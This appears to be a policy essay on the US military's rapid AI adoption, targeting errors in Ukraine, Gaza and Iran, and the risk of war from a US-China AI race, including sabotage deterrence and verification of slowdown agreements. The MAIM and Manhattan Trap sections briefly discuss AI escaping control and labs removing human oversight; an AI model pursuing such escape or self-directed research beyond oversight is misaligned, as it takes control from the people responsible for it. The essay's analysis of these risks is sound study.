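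The Navy's new data and AI strategy, which also covers the Marine Corps, repeats Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. The Decoder reports that the Navy wants language models and AI agents on warships, where they must work even if the enemy cuts communications. A crew cut off in this way couldn't easily ask an expert why a model had started giving strange answers. An "AI War Council" would approve in advance wartime changes to the rules on data sharing and deployment. This could be safer than improvising in a crisis, provided the council considers which checks to keep.

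The waivers and their results are hard to check. The Pentagon isn't known to have published a list of what the Barrier Removal Board has waived. The waivers may have done little harm if they mostly let one service accept another's security approval. But if they let units skip accuracy tests on targeting software, that would be strong evidence that racing leads armed forces to loosen their checks.

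### Rules that got stricter

Some rules have added checks. The Pentagon's chief information officer issued rules for AI-written software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and test it as strictly as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety. Developers must also record which models they used, which would help them trace a fault later.

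Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document gave only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

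Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump made no office responsible for this assurance work and directed no money to it. They are right about the money, but Trump did assign some of the work. He told the defence secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the funds. These could become serious checks, but new models will keep arriving while officials write the methods and wait for the money.

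The defence authorisation act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, required a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security and governance within 180 days. It also gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to create a team that would set standards for AI models' performance, testing and ethical use. Courtney thinks the act provides the guardrails that Hegseth's memorandum lacks, but he found no guidance in either document on how the services should meet both sets of demands at once. In October 2026 the GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, so advice alone had apparently not worked.

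The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises another problem because the people who want drones quickly may also test them. The Senate committee's version would give the command authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are designing the Pentagon's version, say they will expand systems based on evidence and that none will be "declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. That is a demanding standard if soldiers try to break the systems in exercises. But West and Strasiser also count combat performance as evidence, and in combat a fault may go unnoticed until it kills someone.

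### How safe is safe enough?

Nine months before Hegseth's memorandum, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warned of looser military standards. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race with China has let AI companies replace proven safety methods with vaguer ones. Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Even during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed numerical limits on the danger that nuclear power could pose to the public.

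Safety engineers often express how safe a system must be as an allowed rate of failure. The lowest of four standard levels allows a safety function to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows no more than 0.01%. Engineers choose the level based on the harm a failure would cause, then have to show that the particular system meets it where people will use it.

Khlaaf and Myers West say general tests of AI models can't show whether a model is fit for military use. A good score on puzzles is little evidence that a model can distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier through smoke. They also expect lower standards to weaken the United States against China, because a model built on a commercial product gives an enemy more ways to attack the systems it connects to.

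Kane and Chaudhry cite results from HalluLens, a test of whether models invent facts, to show how unreliable frontier models can be. The models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures are poor estimates of the Pentagon's error rate, because the test dates from April 2025 and a military system can look facts up in a database instead of relying on the model's memory. The wide range is more useful than either figure because it shows how much error rates depend on the model and the task, so the Pentagon needs tests of its own.

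Khlaaf and Myers West's rejection of human performance as a standard for military AI is harder to accept. They argue that machines fail in different and less predictable ways, but human analysts also make mistakes when choosing targets, sometimes because they are exhausted. An army that rejected an AI with half their error rate could kill more people as a result. The comparison is fair only if the army knows both error rates and doesn't respond to the lower one by carrying out several times as many strikes.

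### The cost of waiting

The best argument for Hegseth's approach is that delay can kill soldiers too. Trump makes part of this argument in his June memorandum, claiming that AI can protect American forces and reduce harm to civilians. If a new system would stop drones from hitting a base, each month of testing leaves the people there exposed.

Suppose a system would save *L* lives a month and takes *T* months to test. If an army waits for the test, *LT* people die whom the system would have saved. If the test has a probability *p* of finding a fault that would kill *H* people, testing saves *pH* lives on average. The army should test first when *pH* is greater than *LT*.

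Suppose a system would save five soldiers a month but needs three months of testing, so 15 soldiers would die during the wait. The test has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault. The army should deploy the system now if the fault would kill 50 people, because testing would save five lives on average, but it should wait if the fault would kill 500, because testing would save 50.

Hegseth's rule that slowness is the greater risk can therefore be right for one system and wrong for another. His instruction to act as if the country were at war makes officials use a wartime value of *L* even in peacetime, when delaying a targeting program may cause no deaths. He could reply that a war can start at short notice, and American forces were fighting Iran within weeks of his memorandum. Even so, the rule gives officials a reason to hurry the most dangerous systems, where *H* is largest.

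Armies can also speed up testing without abandoning it. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons tells officials to reuse earlier test results and not to repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a change creates a new risk. They may give temporary approval if tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says legal reviews should usually take no more than ten days. This approach saves time mostly by removing repetition, and it would be a better model for frontier AI than a general order to remove blockers.

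### Ukraine

Ukraine has the strongest case for speed, because it is fighting an invasion and Russia keeps changing its jamming methods. A drone that spends six months in testing may no longer work when it reaches the front. In 2023 the Ukrainian government simplified its procedure for accepting new drones into service. The urgency came more from the war itself than from any race with Russia for better AI.

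Ukrainian forces use AI to analyse intelligence and guide drones. Mishra and colleagues describe how Ukrainian forces used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped them strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson in 2022. People had time to check this kind of output before anyone fired.

With a guided drone, the check is much shorter and ends once the pilot has picked a target and the software takes over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian steps into view during that time and jamming has cut the radio link, the pilot can't stop the attack.

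Reuters reported in October 2024 that most Ukrainian units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their piloted attack drones, and that an official in Ukraine's defence-technology programme expected AI to raise this to about 80%. The 80% figure is a forecast from someone promoting the technology. There is no reliable public count of how often these drones hit the wrong thing, with or without AI. Hit rates don't measure this, because a drone can hit the target its pilot chose even when the pilot chose badly.

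### Gaza

The most detailed public account of AI errors in war dates from April 2024, when the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. It rated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza.

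According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then let officers use the list widely without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, whereas a system with an error rate of 0.1% or less would have wrongly marked at most about 37.

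The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to check each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the system. Their accounts were detailed and broadly consistent, but nobody has publicly matched Lavender's errors to particular deaths.

A second system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine had produced 100 in one day. AI can weaken a check in this way without anyone abolishing it. If the number of targets rises much faster than the number of people who review them, each reviewer has to work faster or let targets through unexamined.

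Israel also changed its rules on civilian deaths. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had often not been allowed to risk any. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces still followed the law. Commanders made this decision, so the resulting deaths can't all be blamed on AI errors. But each change made the other more harmful, because a strike on a wrongly marked man could now kill his whole family too.

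The war in Gaza is therefore strong evidence that an army under pressure will accept quick checks and a known error rate. But Hamas wasn't competing with Israel in AI, so the war is only weak evidence about rivalry between great powers. Lavender was much simpler than a frontier model, so an army can make these mistakes without advanced AI.

### American operations in 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, a frontier model, in the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hegseth signed his memorandum six days after the raid, so it can't have caused that use.

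In the war against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system to generate about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and rank them by priority. Kane and Chaudhry write that this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each target depends on how many people shared the work. Ten people working around the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each target, and 100 people could spend almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have examined many of the sites before the war. To judge the quality of the checks, one would need to know how many people did them, what evidence they saw, and how often they rejected the machine's suggestion.

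Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A language model can present a mistaken target with exact coordinates and a fluent explanation, which makes the mistake look like careful work. A reviewer with 14 minutes may then approve it as readily as one with 20 seconds. Conversely, soldiers who have seen a poorly tested model fail may stop using it even when it is right. Either way, rushed evaluation would undermine what Hegseth wants from AI.

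If an American strike hits the wrong building, AI isn't necessarily the cause. The coordinates could come from an old map, or an officer could misread a correct warning. Investigators would have to trace the target back through the software to find out whether Claude proposed it, whether another source supported it, and what the reviewer did. The Pentagon's rules should make this possible, since traceability is one of the five AI principles it adopted in 2020. But the military controls the records, and it could withhold them for the legitimate purpose of protecting its targeting methods or to hide mistakes.

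### Which kind of speed the Pentagon gained

The growth of GenAI.mil and the use of Claude in Iran leave little doubt that the US armed forces are adopting AI faster. The evidence that they have weakened their checks is strong on staffing and the authority to waive rules, but much weaker on whether they have skipped tests. The best evidence of harm is from Gaza, but it involves a different country's forces and an older kind of AI.

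Hegseth's memorandum did little to speed up frontier development. He planned to "leverage" the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already putting into AI, so he was relying on progress that would happen anyway. The 30-day rule could encourage suppliers to release models more often, but a company can do that by splitting one large improvement into several small releases. The Pentagon also plans to let companies train special versions of their models on classified data, but this too is military adoption of AI rather than frontier development.

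## Does the race make war between the powers more likely?

The United States and China would probably each lose more in a war than they could gain. Even a small war destroys things that the two sides could have shared if they had agreed on the outcome in advance. James Fearon, who now doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders fight anyway. His two main reasons were private information and commitment problems, and advanced AI could worsen both.

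### What rivals can't see

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. If both believe each has an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war.

Rival states may fail to find a split they both prefer to war if each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't. For example, if a war over something worth 100 would lose each side 10, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war. No division of 100 can give them both 60. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but both have a reason to lie. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of Soviet fighter planes that reportedly flew over a parade, circled back out of sight and flew over again to make the air force look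 bigger.

Rivals already find it hard to judge each other's AI from the outside. Delaney expects this to get harder as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though a good spy inside the leading project could reveal much of what is hidden. States may also bluff. One that has fallen behind wants to look strong, while one close to a breakthrough may prefer to look weak to avoid being attacked. Cyber weapons are especially hard to bargain over, because a state that proves it can break into a network shows its rival what to repair.

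### When no promise is good enough

Even perfect information wouldn't solve a commitment problem, in which a state can't trust its rival to keep a bargain. Delaney's example is Ukraine, which might give up some territory for a ceasefire but couldn't stop Russia from taking more in a few years unless someone guaranteed its security.

In the example above, suppose 10 of the 100 is available this year and the remaining 90 only after the rival has made an AI breakthrough. The other state has an even chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance after the breakthrough. A war today would settle who gets everything.

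- If the worried state attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.
- If it waits, the rival can give it at most 10 this year. After the breakthrough, the rival would expect 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 from a war over the remaining 90. It would therefore keep a promise to hand over up to 19, but it would have no reason to keep a larger one. The worried state can count on 29 at most.

The state that fears its rival's breakthrough attacks, even though both states would get more from a lasting even split than from war. The rival might sincerely offer such a split today, but nothing would force it to honor the offer after the breakthrough.

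The result depends heavily on what war costs:

| Cost of war to each state | Expected gain from attacking now | Most the worried state can count on if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 24 |
| 10 | 40 | 29 |
| 20 | 30 | 39 |
| 50 | 0 | 69 |

Waiting is better if war would cause each state a loss of more than 15.5. A nuclear war would cause a far greater loss, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would start one over AI. A limited attack on a data centre could escalate, even if the direct loss seems small. If each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, a 5% chance of one adds 50 to the expected loss.

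The worried state also has to believe that the breakthrough will change its chances. If it won't, the rival would later give up as much as 55 of the remaining 90 to avoid a war. With a war cost of 10 and a probability *q* that the breakthrough is decisive, waiting is worth up to 10 + 19*q* + 55(1 − *q*), and attacking is better only if *q* is above about 69%. The threshold is lower if the rival offers less than it could. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had spent some time on the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

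Delaney suggests two ways to make the rival's promises more believable. Better lie detection could show that leaders mean to follow the treaties they sign, and developers could train an AI to refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. Lie detection would help less than it seems, because an honest leader can change his mind or lose office.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The threats range from spying and covert tampering to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. According to an OpenAI study, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026),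 the proposal rests on two dangers that no rival could accept. A state might use AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI.

In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. For the threat to work, the state has to see how close its rival is, be able to stop it, and have made clear what would lead it to act.

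The proposal relies on espionage to follow a rival's progress, which is plausible for now because AI companies can't reliably keep out the best state hackers. But a government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would tighten security, leaving its rival with less information and more reason to worry. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat would deter as nuclear weapons do. This is consistent with Delaney's fear of war, since a state might carry out a threat that had failed to deter its rival.

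Experts also disagree about whether sabotage would stop a project. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could similarly recover by using copies of its model stored elsewhere. If a project were 12 months from a breakthrough and a saboteur set it back by four months every six months, it would still succeed after 24 months. A year's delay could be valuable if the saboteur used the time to catch up or negotiate, but it would also give the victim a year to hide its computers and retaliate.

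Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded to the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can threaten to retaliate, offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive, or protect its projects so well that an attack would fail. It is hard to threaten retaliation for covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. The victim may not even know whether it was attacked, so an ordinary fire in a data centre could start a crisis.

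Clear red lines are probably the hardest condition to meet. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. AI already does part of this work, so a rival would have to decide how much automation is too much, then find out how much each laboratory uses. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence, including red lines that a state would cross early enough for others to respond.

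Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, would tie threats of force to violations of agreed safety standards, such as removing human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research. Such a threat would be easier to understand than a general warning not to get too far ahead, provided that states could agree on the standards and check compliance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics by arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. They may be right that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but that makes MAIM a better forecast of what rivals might do than a reason to expect stability. Fearon's logic applies to sabotage too, and an attack that takes few resources and is easy to deny is more tempting than a war.

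### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two beliefs behind it are true. A government that races presumably believes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states are rational and understand this.

The rival will also know what it stands to lose, so it has a reason to attack before the race ends. If the leader avoids a war, it still has to control a system powerful enough to defeat every army in the world. If it succeeds, a few people in its own government will control that system, and nobody in the country will be strong enough to stop them. A less powerful AI would reduce all three dangers, but states would also have less reason to race for it.

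This argument is a good answer to Aschenbrenner's case for racing, but it works less well against someone who wants a modest lead for ordinary military reasons. A government could also escape part of the trap if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, or noticed too late to act. Chinese leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction would have no reason to attack American data centres. But that ignorance is less likely to last when a president announces, as Trump has, that whoever wins AI wins everything.

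### Why a preventive attack might never come

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash consider a preventive attack unlikely in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Leaders would have to believe several doubtful things: that the rival is about to become far stronger, that an attack would delay this long enough to matter, and that the rival wouldn't respond with something worse. They would also have to agree on this while they still had time to act.

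Many leaders are far from such agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". One of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grow slowly, as they did for computers. In that case, an attack might never seem urgent.

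The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the sceptics. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes before either country had a bomb, but the United States attacked neither. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can.

Fearon doubts whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, so he also sees no case for a pre-emptive attack. On his view, the second state in the example never has close to a 90% chance of losing everything. This counters the argument for preventive war only if leaders share his doubts.

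The Cuban missile crisis is the best reason not to dismiss the risk of war. Soviet missiles in Cuba would have strengthened the Soviet Union without letting it dominate the world, yet President Kennedy risked a war over them. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble over AI would be most likely if one state could plainly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A deliberate attack seems unlikely for now, but one very visible breakthrough could change that quickly.

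### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps agrees that fear and misjudgement could cause a war, but she argues that a quicker and more open approach to AGI would shorten the uncertain period before it arrives. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she calls this period the "pre-AGI zone" and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba.

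She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or how sanctions would affect the economy, and notice risks in their own plans. Each government could build its own system, as long as they all followed common rules for testing it and reporting the results. If both sides forecast that a naval manoeuvre would probably lead to shooting, they might avoid it even without trusting each other.

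A shorter dangerous period isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a slow approach to AGI carries a 1% risk of war each year for 20 years, or about 18% in total. A five-year approach is safer only if it keeps the yearly risk below about 4%. Speed could raise the yearly risk by giving diplomats less time and leaders more reason to panic. For this reason, Fearon thinks it plausible that AGI would be more destabilising if it came sooner.

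Kreps's argument addresses private information but mostly doesn't address the commitment problem. In the earlier example, with a war cost of 10, the worried state attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 22% before it can bargain again. If its chance falls from 50% to 10% over 20 years, it loses two percentage points a year and the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go, but they can't if the whole fall comes in one year. A faster race makes such a sudden fall more likely. Pruet and colleagues give an extreme example, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would have had ten years to prepare for progress they had expected to take a century.

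Delaney points out that openness has a similar drawback, because a state that learns more about its rival's AI may become more frightened. Openness reduces the risk of war if the truth is reassuring. Kreps assumes that governments could at least see rivals' test results and the scale of their training, but she admits that openness is hard to get and that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others revealed theirs. Military priority weakens her case because it is more likely to make states secretive than open, which would give them the speed she wants without the information that makes it safe.

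### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

Rivals could also start a war that neither wanted. Kreps accepts that an AI model's invented answers might drive escalation if people trusted them and passed them along a chain of decisions. Something close to this reportedly happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

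According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Commanders treated it like any other report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation.

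One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim may be exaggerated. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but much more would have had to happen before that dispute became a war. The account depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't comment. Other outlets' versions are all based on CNN's, so they don't confirm it. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

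American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, without a chatbot, when it reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute went no further. AI therefore didn't create this kind of error, and people caught the 2026 mistake sooner than the 1993 one.

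AI did make the error harder to recognise, because the second use of the chatbot made a guess look like checked intelligence. It probably also shortened the time between a false idea and an armed response. One source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the sources said similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. If that is right, the Pentagon's push to adopt AI quickly is increasing this danger even if frontier models stop improving. Better models might reduce it, since they should invent fewer answers.

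### Minutes to decide

In a nuclear crisis, leaders may not have time to check whether a warning is real. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes much less. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

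A good AI system might have recognised the sunlight. But most alarms from even a very accurate system will be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes one of them for an attack. If a real attack comes once in 100 years, about 99% of the alarms are false. A system ten times as accurate would raise a false alarm only once in ten years, but about 91% of its alarms would still be false. Officers who had seen it make no mistakes for nine years might trust the next alarm more than they should.

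The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make going to war politically easier. If one side's AI can plan and order a strike in minutes, the other side has a reason to automate its response. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, built to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground. They also worry that an enemy could deceive the AI. Crediting Kenneth Payne, they add that an AI that expects every government to act rationally might have misread the Cuban missile crisis.

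In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is useful, but it doesn't cover the warnings and analysis that leaders see before they decide. AI can influence a decision this way even when it has no authority to make it, just as the chatbot had no authority to board the Chinese ship.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is where an AI race could most easily worsen an existing conflict. Brundage points out that a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are essential to making most of the world's advanced AI chips. China could slow American AI development by blockading or invading Taiwan, without attacking the United States.

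The chip plants have also discouraged war, because both powers need the chips they make. American export controls weaken this deterrent, since China has less to lose from a war that destroys plants whose best chips it can't buy. Letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China partly restores the deterrent. China would gain little by capturing the plants, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers that would stop coming.

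An attack on Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop a breakthrough. It would cut off new chips, but American data centres would keep those already installed, which Pruet and colleagues estimate at more than five million. These might be enough to finish a decisive model that was only months away. To have much effect, China would have to attack years earlier, risking war with the United States when its leaders had the least evidence that superintelligence was coming.

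China wanted control of Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there. A race in AI is therefore more likely to affect how the two powers behave in a crisis over the island than to cause one by itself. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon make Taiwan impossible to take, they might see a crisis as their last chance. American leaders might be more willing to fight for the island if they thought they would lose the race without its chips. New chip plants in the United States would reduce that fear, but Chinese leaders might take them as a sign that the United States cared less about defending Taiwan.

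## Can rivals agree to slow down?

The United States and China could make a race less dangerous by slowing down together, but neither can be sure the other would slow down. Even if one were sure, it might keep racing because it could then win easily.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose between a normal pace of development and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The state that builds AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either state accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of AI and war between great powers.

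Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 10. Each cell gives the state's own payoff first, then its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **State accelerates** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates. The rival is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 50, although they would get 60 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it alone, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

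Now suppose that both states come to believe acceleration is more dangerous, so that *c* is 30.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **State accelerates** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A state now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back. It still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate, because 30 is more than 10. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both states can settle on restraint, but they can also get stuck in a race that neither wants.

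The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), a state's expected gain from accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Here that gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If leaders decide that AGI would bring world domination and *A* rises to 200, the gain becomes 45, and the states are in a dilemma even if *c* is 30. If leaders decide that extra effort would gain them only a few months and *x* rises to 0.4, the gain falls to 8 with the original *A*, and a *c* of 10 is enough to make restraint possible. Someone who warns leaders that superintelligence is both very dangerous and decisive in war therefore gives them reasons both to stop and to hurry.

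When the danger is greater, a state also needs less trust in its rival to justify holding back. In the second table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If *c* were 100, a chance of one in five would be enough.

The model assumes that both governments see the same dangers. If one thinks *c* is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first accelerates whatever the second does, and the second then accelerates too. The model also assumes that acceleration by one state is as dangerous as acceleration by both. If *c* were 30 when one state accelerated and 60 when both did, a state whose rival was accelerating would get 0 by accelerating too and 10 by holding back, so neither would accelerate.

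Researchers disagree about whether rivals can agree to slow down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the two states end up sabotaging each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to, and that a state's own decision affects what its opponent does.

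### What inspectors would have to see

Two states may keep an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma if each knows that cheating will restart the race. Using the numbers in the first table, and leaving out what AI earns in the meantime, this threat is enough to deter cheating if AGI has a less than 50% chance of arriving before the other state notices. That gives the other state about three years to detect cheating if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and one year if the chance is 50%.

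An agreement to slow frontier development would have to limit something that outsiders can check:

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see today | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Most production and licensed exports | Smuggled chips, and chips rented in another country |
| Data centres | Large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
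| Large training runs | Little, unless the developer cooperates | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Military use | Some weapons and exercises | Software, and who really makes the decisions |

The best chips are easiest to count when they are new, because few factories can make them. But a country's companies can also use chips abroad by renting computing power from overseas data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in these data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

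Satellites can find the largest data centres, which use hundreds of megawatts. But a site with 10,000 advanced chips might need only about 20 megawatts, so it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial data centre.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors could then take records from a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the log was accurate. Inspectors would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips are, and developers would have to let them in.

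The limits would also have to tighten over time. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much effective training after two years.

Military and classified work is the hardest to check, because an inspector who confirmed that a state was keeping its promise could also learn how to attack its systems. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to show a Chinese inspector more than it shows its own supplier. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors partly solved this problem by counting the warheads on each other's missiles under covers that hid the design. A device that reported only how much computing a military site did might work similarly, if each side could trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

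No such count would show whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire. An operator could show an inspector that it does, then change the software the next day. Inspectors could ask for records of past strikes, but the army that owned the drone would also control the records.

### From the Baruch Plan to arms control

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it was still the only country with the bomb. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the mines. It would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

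The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying the weapons first and agreeing on controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side had reason to distrust the other, since the Americans were testing bombs in the Pacific that July and Soviet scientists were already working on their own. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later.

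A freeze on frontier AI would also raise the problem of which step comes first. If the United States and China both stopped today, the United States would keep whatever lead it has, so China might want to catch up first. If the United States had to slow down before inspections began, it would have to trust China when China had the most to gain by cheating.

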